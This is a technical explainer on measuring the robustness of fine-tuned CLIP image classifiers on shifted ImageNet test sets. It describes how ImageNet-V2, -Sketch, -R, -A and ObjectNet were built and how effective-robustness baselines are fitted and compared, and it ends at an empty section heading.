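# Robustness of fine-tuned image classifiers on shifted ImageNet test sets: what weight averaging and changes to training achieve

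## The models and the shifted test sets

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, such as goldfish and volcanoes. The standard way to build a strong classifier is to fine-tune a large model, which means taking one that has already learned from a much broader collection of images and training it further on ImageNet. Fine-tuning raises accuracy on ImageNet but often lowers it on pictures of the same objects from other sources. Work on robustness tries to keep accuracy high on those other pictures.

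In *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, Buades and Lisani (2026) studied CLIP ViT-B/32, a widely used pre-trained model, and two public versions of it that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet in separate runs. The first run raised accuracy on ImageNet from 63.3% to 78.2%, but lowered it from 31.8% to 23.8% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, and from 67.7% to 58.7% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, cartoons and the like.

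| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 63.3% | 31.8% | 67.7% | 42.2% |
| Fine-tuned, first run | 78.2% | 23.8% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Fine-tuned, second run | 78.4% | 25.0% | 59.2% | 41.4% |

The second run gave much the same result, so the loss is not an accident of one training run. The loss is also uneven. It was about nine points on ImageNet-R and less than one on ImageNet-Sketch, although both consist largely of images that are not photographs of real objects. Buades and Lisani held back a random fifth of the three shifted sets for another purpose, so those columns cover the remaining 80%. The meaning of such numbers depends on how the model makes its predictions and how the pictures were chosen.

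### From pre-training to fine-tuning

The people who built ImageNet gathered candidate pictures from image search services such as Flickr, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the ones that showed the class in question. Their instructions ruled out paintings and drawings. Besides the training images, ImageNet has a validation set of 50,000 pictures, described in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), and most papers use it as their test set. A model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of these pictures for which its first choice is correct. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same share on a shifted test set.

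Some of the ImageNet validation labels are wrong, so a model would have to match those mistakes to get a perfect score. Each image also has only one label, though many show several objects. ImageNet-ReaL relabels the same images, correcting some of the original labels and allowing more than one per image.

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, a very large set of numerical values. Pre-training is the first and broadest round of training. OpenAI pre-trained CLIP, released in 2021, on images from the web and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has two parts, one that turns an image into a list of numbers (its features) and one that does the same for text. Training made the two lists more similar when the image and text belonged together and less similar when they did not. "ViT-B/32" means that the image part is a "base"-size vision transformer, which cuts each image into patches 32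 pixels wide.

Such a model can act as a zero-shot classifier, meaning that it can classify images without any training on labelled ImageNet images. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and the text part of the model turns each description into features. The model then predicts the class c whose description features g(c) have the largest dot product f(x)·g(c) with the features f(x) of the image x, where both are scaled to length one. The 63.3% in the example above comes from this classifier.

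Two common methods improve a pre-trained model's performance on ImageNet. A linear probe keeps the network fixed and trains only a last layer that maps the features to the 1,000 classes, so it can reweight the features but not change them. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the network on the labelled ImageNet images, so it can also change the features. The falls in the table followed full fine-tuning. A checkpoint is a set of weights saved from a training run.

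The shifted test sets below all contain what researchers call natural shifts, meaning that the pictures differ from ImageNet's because of how people made or collected them. Other sets contain artificial shifts. ImageNet-C, for example, applies 19 computer-generated corruptions to the ordinary validation images.

### ImageNet-V2

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the same ImageNet validation images for most of a decade, so the models might have become good at those images in particular. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as its documentation allowed. The new images came from Flickr and dated from a similar period to ImageNet's. Mechanical Turk workers saw grids of 48 candidates and selected those that belonged to a given class, with at least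 ten workers for each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. The grids also included images from the original validation set, so the team could estimate their selection frequencies too.

They drew three test sets from this one pool, each with 10,000 pictures, ten per class. They also checked the results by hand and removed wrong labels.

| Version | How the team chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy against ImageNet |
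|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | to match the selection frequencies of the original images, class by class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment. MatchedFrequency comes closest to that, and "ImageNet-V2" on its own normally refers to this version. Checking which version a paper used is still worthwhile, because the choice changes average accuracy by about 14 points, more than most robustness methods do.

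On MatchedFrequency, models lost between 11 and 14 points of accuracy. The best model on the old images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues dismissed chance as the cause, since random variation with 10,000 pictures is around one point either way. Overfitting to the old validation images didn't fit the results either, because it should have made the newest and most heavily tuned models lose the most. Those models lost slightly less. Each extra point on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, despite their efforts to match them to the old ones.

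Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained how this could happen even if nobody made a mistake. Ten workers' answers give only a rough estimate of a picture's true selection frequency. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a quality filter, but the Flickr candidates, many of which were poor, had not. If a Flickr picture and an ImageNet picture both have an estimate of 0.75, the Flickr picture's estimate is more likely to be too high and the ImageNet picture's too low, so matching the two on their estimates replaces an easier picture with a harder one.

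Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins from two piles, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip each coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will show ten heads. Only new flips can distinguish it from a rigged coin.

They also worked out a simple model of the effect. Suppose that the true selection frequencies of Flickr candidates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and those of ImageNet pictures one with parameters a + 1 and b, which lies somewhat higher. If n workers judge each picture, the matched set has the distribution

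n/(n + a + b) · p_ImageNet + (a + b)/(n + a + b) · p_Flickr

where the two p's are the original distributions. With a = b = 2 and ten workers, the matched set behaves as if 71% of it came from the ImageNet distribution and 29% from the unfiltered candidates. More workers shrink the second part, but no finite number removes it. The model is a toy, and Engstrom and colleagues used a more elaborate one for their estimates.

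Engstrom and colleagues also collected new readings from 40 workers per picture. ImageNet-V2's pictures averaged 80.7%, almost five points below ImageNet's 85.2%, whereas in the first experiment they had been about two points above. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the original 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained.

Most of the drop on ImageNet-V2 therefore reflects harder pictures, and a headline such as "classifiers lose twelve points on new data of the same kind" overstates the problem. The added difficulty matters much less when comparing two models on the same 10,000 pictures, since both face it. A gain on ImageNet-V2 means that a model does better on ordinary web photographs that are a little less clear-cut than ImageNet's. Because accuracy on the two sets moves together so closely, most of such a gain usually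 comes with higher ID accuracy. The part of interest is the remaining gain, called effective robustness.

The extra difficulty of ImageNet-V2 may also be greater for models than for people. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, reports on five people trained to label images from both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. On the 590 object classes, human accuracy was 4% higher than the best 2020 model's on ImageNet and 11% higher on ImageNet-V2. Models have improved since then, but the comparison suggests that the ImageNet-V2 images are not simply bad.

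### ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) designed ImageNet-Sketch, by contrast, to differ as much as possible from ordinary photographs while keeping the ImageNet classes. As described in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, they searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted the results to black and white, and took 100 pictures for each of the 1,000 classes. They deleted by hand the pictures that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. They aimed for 50 pictures per class, as in the ImageNet validation set, and ended up with about 50,000 in total.

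Classes with fewer than 50 drawings left after the cleaning were filled up with flipped and rotated copies. One drawing can therefore count several times in those classes, so the set contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. The pictures for at least one class, "pirate ship", were collected incorrectly, and a later team left that class out when it reused the drawings.

Sketches show outlines but lack colour and most of the surface texture that ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on. AlexNet scored 56.5% on ImageNet in tests by Recht and colleagues and 12.0% on ImageNet-Sketch in tests by Wang and colleagues. A model may improve on ImageNet-Sketch because it makes more use of shape or because it saw many drawings during pre-training, and the score alone is not enough to separate these explanations.

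A small gain in accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch can hide much larger changes in which images a model classifies correctly. Wang and colleagues trained AlexNet with a penalty that discourages a network from relying on small local patches, and its accuracy rose by one point. The new network correctly classified 1,617 images that the old one got wrong, but misclassified 1,098 that the old one got right. Both networks were correct on another 5,025.

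ImageNet-R (R for renditions) has 30,000 images and covers a wider range of styles. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, searched mainly on Flickr for class names together with words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "sculpture", "tattoo", "toy" and "video game". Mechanical Turk workers checked the results, then graduate students checked them again and removed pictures with wrong or multiple labels.

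ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues left out some classes, such as radiators, because they rarely appear in art. They left out others because they were too similar to label reliably, since few annotators could tell a cartoon of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier. They also wanted the classes to be different enough that a classifier's mistakes would be egregious.

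Networks trained on ImageNet alone are much less accurate on the renditions. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network of medium size, correctly classified 92.1% of the ordinary ImageNet pictures from these 200 classes but only 36.1% of the renditions. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a similar collection about ten times as large, raised accuracy on the renditions only to 37.2%. Pre-training on a billion Instagram pictures could help, but Instagram is full of renditions and ImageNet excludes them, so Hendrycks and colleagues did not count this as evidence that pre-training itself helps. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) raises the same doubt about models trained on Instagram and on JFT-300M, another very large collection. These models did best on ImageNet-R, but it was unclear how many renditions their training data contained. The doubt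 also applies to CLIP, whose training images came from the web.

A gain on ImageNet-R also need not carry over to other shifts. In the same study, two forms of data augmentation, which distort the training images in varied ways, together raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 46.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested such augmentations on photographs of shop fronts, training on North American shops and testing on French ones. The error rate roughly doubled on the French shops whichever augmentation they used. They suggest that augmentation may mainly correct a dependence on texture, whereas French shop fronts differ in architecture.

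Papers often report results on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch and then average them, but the two sets share images. ImageNet-R includes the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch for its 200 classes, except for mirrored duplicates, all-black images and the pirate ships. ImageNet-Sketch has 50 drawings per class, so the overlap is at most 10,000 images, or a third of ImageNet-R. The average therefore counts some drawings twice, and a method that helps with line drawings raises the scores on both sets.

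Despite the overlap, fine-tuning can affect ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch very differently. In the opening example, it lowered accuracy by nine points on ImageNet-R and by less than one on ImageNet-Sketch. If accuracy on line drawings fell as little in ImageNet-R as in ImageNet-Sketch, most of the loss on ImageNet-R must come from its other styles, but this is a guess because the two sets use different lists of classes. The average over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which fell from 47.2% to 41.3%, does not show this difference.

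### ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded large numbers of labelled pictures from iNaturalist (a site where users post animals and plants), Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, on ten different crops of each picture, and discarded the picture if either network classified any crop correctly. They also discarded any picture for which either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

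Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, came up constantly, so the team next limited each confusion to 15 pictures. Finally, they hand-picked pictures that were clear, correctly labelled and showed only one of the classes. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the team picked 80 of those for the set. The whole process produced 7,500 pictures across 200 classes.

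Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students classified about 90% of these pictures correctly, while ordinary classifiers that reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes got a few per cent right. Looking through tens of thousands of candidates, the team found that networks often relied on an object's surroundings, associating feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and wood with nails.

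Because ImageNet-A was filtered against ResNet-50, that network's score is close to zero by construction, and comparing other models with it is pointless. Some of ResNet-50's mistakes will also be peculiar to it, so a different network with no greater ability should avoid a few of them. By this argument, part of any other network's score on ImageNet-A would come from being different from ResNet-50, not from being better.

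The test results give the argument only limited support. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues) lists scores for 27 networks. AlexNet, which is weaker than ResNet-50 and built quite differently, got 1.8%, VGG16 got 2.6% and DenseNet-121 got 2.2%. If differing from ResNet-50 were enough to raise the score, these networks should have done better. Most of the pictures are evidently hard for convolutional networks of that period in general. Larger or improved designs did score higher, with 6.1% for ResNet-152, 22.4% for Res2Net-152 and 28.2% for DeiT-base, a vision transformer. For the transformer, it is harder to say how much of the gain comes from ability and how much from having different weaknesses.

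The two filter networks were trained on ImageNet's training images, so ImageNet-A is in effect a collection of errors that such training tends to produce. A CLIP model is not initially trained on ImageNet's labels, but fine-tuning trains it on the same images, and it may learn some of the same shortcuts, including the one involving hummingbird feeders. That would fit the fall from 31.8% to 23.8%, although Buades and Lisani did not test this explanation. A gain on ImageNet-A can therefore mean that a model is better at classifying cluttered or unusual scenes or, if the model was fine-tuned, that it has avoided learning shortcuts from ImageNet.

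### ObjectNet

Many papers include ObjectNet in their averages. Barbu and colleagues made it purely as a test set and aimed for less bias than in other collections. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, reports that it has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. Only those 113 are usable for an ImageNet classifier. They contain 18,574 images according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), for which the researchers drew a box around the object in each image.

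ObjectNet's objects vary more than ImageNet's in rotation, scale, contrast and how much of them is hidden. Leading models did about 40 to 45% worse on it than on ImageNet. Its scenes also tend to contain several objects, whereas an ImageNet picture often shows only one. If the label is "chair" and a classifier names the table beside it, the answer is marked wrong even though it arguably fits the picture. A gain on ObjectNet can therefore mean that a model is better at recognising a chair from an unusual angle, better at guessing which object the label refers to, or both.

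An unusual clause in ObjectNet's licence forbids using the dataset to tune a model's parameters. Choosing any method's settings by the model's score on ObjectNet would come very close to violating that clause.

### Scoring a set with fewer classes

An ImageNet classifier gives each picture 1,000 scores, one for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each contain only 200 of these classes, so the other 800 are always wrong answers. If the model can still choose them, it may mistake a golden retriever for one of the many dog breeds that the test set does not contain. Evaluations therefore usually ignore the scores for those 800 classes. If C is the set of 200 classes in the test set and z_c(x) is the model's score for class c on picture x, the restricted prediction is the c in C with the largest z_c(x). One of the two networks used to filter ImageNet-A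 made its predictions this way.

Restricting the outputs to fewer classes makes the task easier, even on ordinary pictures. Recht and colleagues measured an accuracy of 78.3% for a ResNet-152 on the full ImageNet validation set. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 93.2% for the same type of network on ordinary pictures from the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, and 41.3% on the renditions. With the same classes on both sides, the loss is 51.9 points. Subtracting 41.3 from 78.3 gives a loss of only 37 points, because having fewer and more distinct classes to choose from offsets part of the harm done by the shift.

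The opening example has the same problem. The pre-trained CLIP model scored 67.7% on ImageNet-R and 63.3% on ImageNet, but these scores don't establish that embroidery is easier for it to classify than photographs. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning avoids this problem, as long as both versions choose from the same classes.

An ID score on the matching classes also shows when the gap between ID and shifted accuracy shrinks without any improvement on the shifted images. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 after adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny changes designed to fool it. The gap between ordinary pictures and renditions shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because accuracy on the ordinary pictures fell from 92.1% to 74.9%, while accuracy on the renditions fell less, from 36.1% to 31.4%.

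ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each have 200 classes, but the classes differ, so each test set needs its own restricted ID score. For example, Hugging Face's *ImageNet-R* contains the Afghan hound, but the class list in Hugging Face's *ImageNet-A* does not. The supplement to the ImageNet-A paper prints two different lists of 200 classes under the heading for ImageNet-A. The second matches the list in the ImageNet-A repository. The first is in all likelihood the list for ImageNet-R, printed in the wrong place, because it includes the Afghan hound, strawberries and pirate ships, as well as the snow leopard, which the paper names as a class that ImageNet-A leaves out. Compared by class code, the two lists have 86 classes in common, so fewer than half the classes in either set belong to the other.

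ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so predictions need no restriction. ObjectNet requires restricting predictions to the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. An average over all five sets therefore combines accuracies measured with four different lists of possible answers, and a point of accuracy on one set is not equivalent to a point on another.

### How much room is left

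The remaining gap is clearest on ImageNet-A, because a human accuracy figure is available for it. People reach about 90% and the pre-trained ViT-B/32 reaches 31.8%, some 58 points lower. Even the best of the merged models that Buades and Lisani built from the three checkpoints reached only 35.8%. Their highest scores were 71.5% on ImageNet-R and 48.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and they got these by using images from the shifted sets to choose among candidate weights.

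ViT-B/32 is one of the smaller CLIP models, so these numbers show how much that model could still improve and are no guide to today's strongest pre-trained models. A three-point gain on ImageNet-A means something different for a model at 24% than for one close to the human figure, where the remaining errors may include wrong labels and pictures that people also misread. On ImageNet-V2 there is less room for improvement. If Engstrom and colleagues are right, only three or four points of the twelve-point drop remain once the pictures are equally difficult, and a method would have to make the model better at hard photographs in general to recover all twelve.

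## Separating robustness from higher accuracy

Models with higher ID accuracy usually score higher on shifted test sets too, even if nobody tried to make them robust. Before crediting a method with robustness, researchers therefore need to know what OOD accuracy an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would reach.

### How closely the two accuracies move together

Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 existing ImageNet classifiers for *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a survey about 100 times larger than earlier ones. They used 213 test settings, which covered seven natural shifts (among them ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and several sets of video frames) and many computer-made distortions. They sorted the classifiers into 78 standard models, which learned from the ordinary ImageNet training images without any special aim of robustness,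 86 models with some change meant to add robustness, and 30 that had seen much more data. (The three counts add up to 194, ten short of the total.)

They then plotted each model with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. On ImageNet-V2, the standard models fall almost exactly on a line. Its r², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, rounds to 1.00. On ObjectNet, r² is 0.95. Newer, more accurate network designs usually sit further up the line, not above it.

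Taori and colleagues varied the amount of ordinary training data by training some networks on between a half and a thirty-second of the ImageNet training images, and others on only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. Accuracy changed a good deal, but these models too stayed on the line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNet-V2 accuracy.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the work to more than 3,000 models and to other kinds of image. They included older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests, which followed the same lines as neural networks. On ImageNet-V2 the fit had an R² of 0.996 across 219 models. R² was above 0.99 for several variants of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and 0.984 for satellite images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, longer training, different settings and smaller training sets all moved models along the line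 without changing it. ImageNet-V2 is the only shifted ImageNet set among the main fits they list, so the evidence for the other sets in this report comes mostly from the survey of 204 models.

It isn't obvious why there should be a line at all. Standard theory only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, and within those limits OOD accuracy could vary freely. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line does appear. Suppose there are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each picture is a point that scatters around a centre yμ with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ is then correct with probability Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. Now let the shift multiply the distance between the classes by s, multiply the spread by n, and push the centres a distance t in a random direction Δ. Working out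 the new accuracy and applying the inverse of Φ to both sides gives

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (s/n) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + t(θ·Δ) / (nσ‖θ‖)

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero. Every linear classifier therefore lies close to a single line with slope s/n, whatever its training method.

The argument holds only if θ was chosen without any knowledge of Δ. Pre-training on other data can break this condition because that data may contain information about the shift, and the classifier can then lie above the line. A CLIP model that saw many drawings from the web before being tested on ImageNet-Sketch would be an example. Real photographs don't follow the bell-shaped distributions in the theoretical model, which Miller and colleagues present as a starting point.

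### The baseline curve and effective robustness

Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages has to fail somewhere. Researchers therefore stretch both axes first, and the usual choice is the logit:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The logit of an accuracy is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 76% becomes 1.15, 90% becomes 2.20 and 99% becomes 4.60, so a gain of one percentage point raises the logit more when accuracy is already near 100%. Miller and colleagues instead used the probit, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ, which has a similar shape.

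On the stretched axes, Taori and colleagues fitted a straight line to the standard models only, which gives a slope a and an intercept b. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) undoes the logit and turns the line back into a curve in ordinary percentages. (This σ has nothing to do with the spread in the model above.) The curve is the baseline:

β(x) = σ(a · logit(x) + b)

It gives the OOD accuracy to expect from a standard model with ID accuracy x. Effective robustness is whatever a model has beyond that:

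ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

EfficientNet-L2, which Google trained with 300 million extra images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. A standard model with that accuracy would lose 8.6 points on ImageNet-V2, but EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

In a hypothetical example, a fit gives a = 0.9 and b = −0.5 for some shifted set, and a new training method turns model A into model B.

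| Hypothetical model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Baseline at that ID accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 65% | 63.1% | 1.9 points |
| B | 80% | 68% | 67.9% | 0.1 points |

For model A, the odds of a correct answer are 0.76 / 0.24 = 3.17, and their logarithm is 1.153. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.5 gives 0.537, and σ(0.537) is 0.631. For model B, the odds are 4, and the same steps give 0.679.

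B's accuracy is three points higher than A's OOD and four points higher ID. For a standard model, a four-point ID gain would have brought almost five points OOD. Effective robustness therefore fell from 1.9 points for A to 0.1 for B, which means B has lost nearly all of A's advantage over a standard model with the same ID accuracy. A paper that reported only the OOD gain could still present the method as a success.

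The gap between ID and OOD accuracy cannot replace the baseline, because it can shrink as accuracy rises even when effective robustness stays the same. The gap is 11 points for A and 12 for B, which correctly suggests that A is more robust. But a model exactly on the curve would have a gap of 12.9 points at 76% ID accuracy and 12.1 at 80%, although it has no effective robustness at either accuracy.

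### Whether OOD accuracy rose at all

Effective robustness can also mislead when used alone, because a method can raise it while making the classifier worse on every test set. Miller and colleagues describe a trivial way to do this. If 5% of model B's answers, picked at random, are replaced with random guesses among the 1,000 classes, its ID accuracy drops to 76.0% and its OOD accuracy to 64.6%. The baseline OOD accuracy at 76.0% ID accuracy is 63.1%, so effective robustness rises from 0.1 points to 1.5.

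Taori and colleagues therefore ask for a second number, relative robustness, which is simply the change in OOD accuracy:

τ = OOD accuracy with the method − OOD accuracy without it

τ is +3 points for the step from A to B and −3.4 points for the random guesses. Real methods can also have positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness. Among the ResNet-50s in the survey, adversarially trained versions averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness and −8.5 points of relative robustness on one set of video frames.

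Taori and colleagues count a method as useful if ρ and τ are both positive. That rule suits their survey, where the unmodified model is normally a standard one with effective robustness close to zero. It works less well for a model that starts far above the curve, as CLIP does on some of these test sets. Model B passes the rule, with ρ = 0.1 and τ = 3, even though the method lowered its effective robustness by 1.8 points. For fine-tuning, the change in ρ therefore matters more than whether ρ is positive.

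In the opening example, fine-tuning lowered the CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by less than a point but raised its ID accuracy by 15 points. Any baseline that rises with ID accuracy is much higher after a gain that large, so the model's effective robustness fell by far more than its ImageNet-Sketch accuracy did.

### How much depends on the fit

Every value of ρ is a distance from a curve fitted to a particular set of models. Taori and colleagues left the models with extra data out of the fit, and including them would have raised the curve and lowered every model's effective robustness. In the example, moving b from −0.50 to −0.45 lowers ρ from 1.9 points to 0.7 for A and from 0.1 to −0.9 for B. The difference between the two models hardly changes, so comparisons are safer than single values. When two models have the same ID accuracy, the curve predicts the same OOD accuracy for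 both, so the difference in their effective robustness equals the difference in their OOD accuracy.

Standard models also scatter around the curve. Four of the survey's ordinary ResNet-50s, from different training runs and with ID accuracies between 75.7% and 76.1%, have effective robustness of −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and +0.3 points on ImageNet-V2, though none was designed to affect robustness. A reported gain of half a point on that set could therefore come from retraining the same network, and each accuracy also has its own confidence interval.

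The curve is also less certain at high accuracy. The best standard model in the survey reached 84.7% on ImageNet, so the baseline for EfficientNet-L2, which scored 88.3%, is an extrapolation. So is the baseline for any fine-tuned model that scores above 85%.

A single straight line does not fit the relationship between ImageNet and ImageNet-A accuracy, even on stretched axes. Standard models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, which is what random guessing among 200 classes would give. Above ResNet-50, each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues call this bend a knee and attribute most of it to the dataset's filtering, which kept photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Weaker networks also fail on most of these photographs, whereas stronger ones recognise many of them.

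For ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues fitted the baseline in two pieces that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy. A single line through all the models would run above the points near the bend and below those at the top, so the best models would appear robust merely because they are accurate. Even with two pieces, an error of half a point in ID accuracy moves the baseline by four points or more where it is steep. Anyone quoting effective robustness on ImageNet-A should therefore say how the baseline was fitted, and comparisons at equal ID accuracy are more trustworthy on this test set.

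### Models with different training data

The baseline uses ImageNet accuracy to measure how good a model is in general. This is reasonable for a model trained on ImageNet, but less so for one trained on captioned web images, because ImageNet already differs somewhat from its training data.

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that the choice of ID test can change which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images, and used ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. With ImageNet as the ID test, the YFCC models mostly lay above the line for ImageNet models and so looked more robust. They then built a second ID test from held-out YFCC images, which they labelled automatically by matching the captions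 with ImageNet class names. On this test, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the line for YFCC models.

Both results have the same cause. A model tends to score lower on ID images that don't resemble its training images. The curve maps that low score to a low expected OOD accuracy, which the model easily exceeds, so it looks robust.

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues use one ID test set for each kind of training data. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet images and y its accuracy on images from the other collection, the baseline becomes

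β(x, y) = σ(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

which is a flat plane on stretched axes instead of a line. Effective robustness is again the actual OOD accuracy minus this value. To fit the plane they trained models on each collection separately and on mixtures of the two. They repeated the exercise with 15 million images from LAION, another web collection, and then applied the fitted planes to models that had played no part in the fit, such as OpenCLIP, a public family of CLIP models.

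The table gives their average effective robustness over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, in points. For the last two rows, training started from CLIP models that the team had pre-trained on LAION.

| Models pre-trained on LAION | Baseline from ImageNet alone | Baseline from ImageNet and LAION |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, 15 million images | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Zero-shot, OpenCLIP | 22.6 | 1.3 |
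| After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet | −1.3 | 2.0 |
| Average of pre-trained and fine-tuned weights | 8.3 | 4.7 |

Most of the zero-shot models' advantage disappears when in-distribution accuracy is measured on more than ImageNet. Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models have no more effective robustness than standard classifiers, and that earlier papers overstated CLIP's effective robustness by using ImageNet alone.

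The extra coefficient alone does not explain the better fit. On ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982, and for the OpenCLIP models the average prediction error over the four sets fell from 22.6 points to 2.6.

It is less clear what the result means for robustness. Like CLIP's own training data, LAION may well include cartoons and drawings. If so, accuracy on LAION already reflects some of the ability that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are meant to test, and the plane subtracts real robustness along with the artefact. Shi and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that the two ID sets are closer to each other than to the shifted sets. They also concede that the shifted sets may not be much of a shift for a model with very broad pre-training. The model's higher accuracy on sketches is real and useful to anyone who needs to classify them. The dispute is over whether to call it robustness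 or the effect of training on more kinds of picture.

The lower rows matter more for fine-tuning. Averaging the weights beats ordinary fine-tuning by 9.6 points of effective robustness when ImageNet is the only ID test, but by only 2.7 points when both tests are used. Part of the reason is that ordinary fine-tuning scores higher on the second measure, presumably because it lowers accuracy on LAION images and so lowers the baseline too. The gain from averaging is also uneven across the test sets. Against the two-test baseline, the averaged models have 10.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, 7.4 on ImageNet-R, 0.8 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.3 on ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues decline to draw a firm conclusion about averaged weights because it is unclear what counts as the training data of such a model.

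Their remedy also requires a test set that matches the pre-training data, and OpenAI has not released the data behind the original CLIP, so ImageNet remains the practical choice of ID test set for the model in the opening example. Comparing two fine-tuned versions of that model avoids the most obvious source of error, because they share the same pre-training. That error can still affect a comparison between either version and a network trained only on ImageNet.

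### A ratio with the same name

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, uses "effective robustness" differently, to mean OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. Ponnock notes that the definitions differ, but a reader who sees only a table of results could easily miss this.

In the hypothetical example, the ratio is nearly the same for model A (65/76 = 0.855) and model B (68/80 = 0.850), while effective robustness in the original sense drops from 1.9 points to 0.1. The ratio doesn't reflect this drop because it includes no baseline. A model exactly on the curve would have a ratio of 0.831 at 76% ID accuracy and 0.848 at 80%, so A is above the ordinary ratio for its accuracy and B is close to it.

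Robustness can even rise under one definition and fall under the other. If B had scored 68.5% on the shifted set, its ratio would be 0.856, slightly above A's, but its distance from the curve would be only 0.6 points. This happened in Ponnock's experiments, which trained small vision transformers to copy the attention patterns of a pre-trained one. The longer the models trained, the higher their ratio (a correlation of 0.978 across 15 runs), but their distance from a baseline fell.

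The ratio does have advantages. It needs no fitted curve, and the trick with random guesses leaves it at 0.850. The two definitions always rank models with equal ID accuracy the same way, and Ponnock's main comparisons are between models of equal or nearly equal accuracy. But fine-tuning usually changes ID accuracy a great deal, so it is essential to check which definition a paper uses.

### Where the correlation fails

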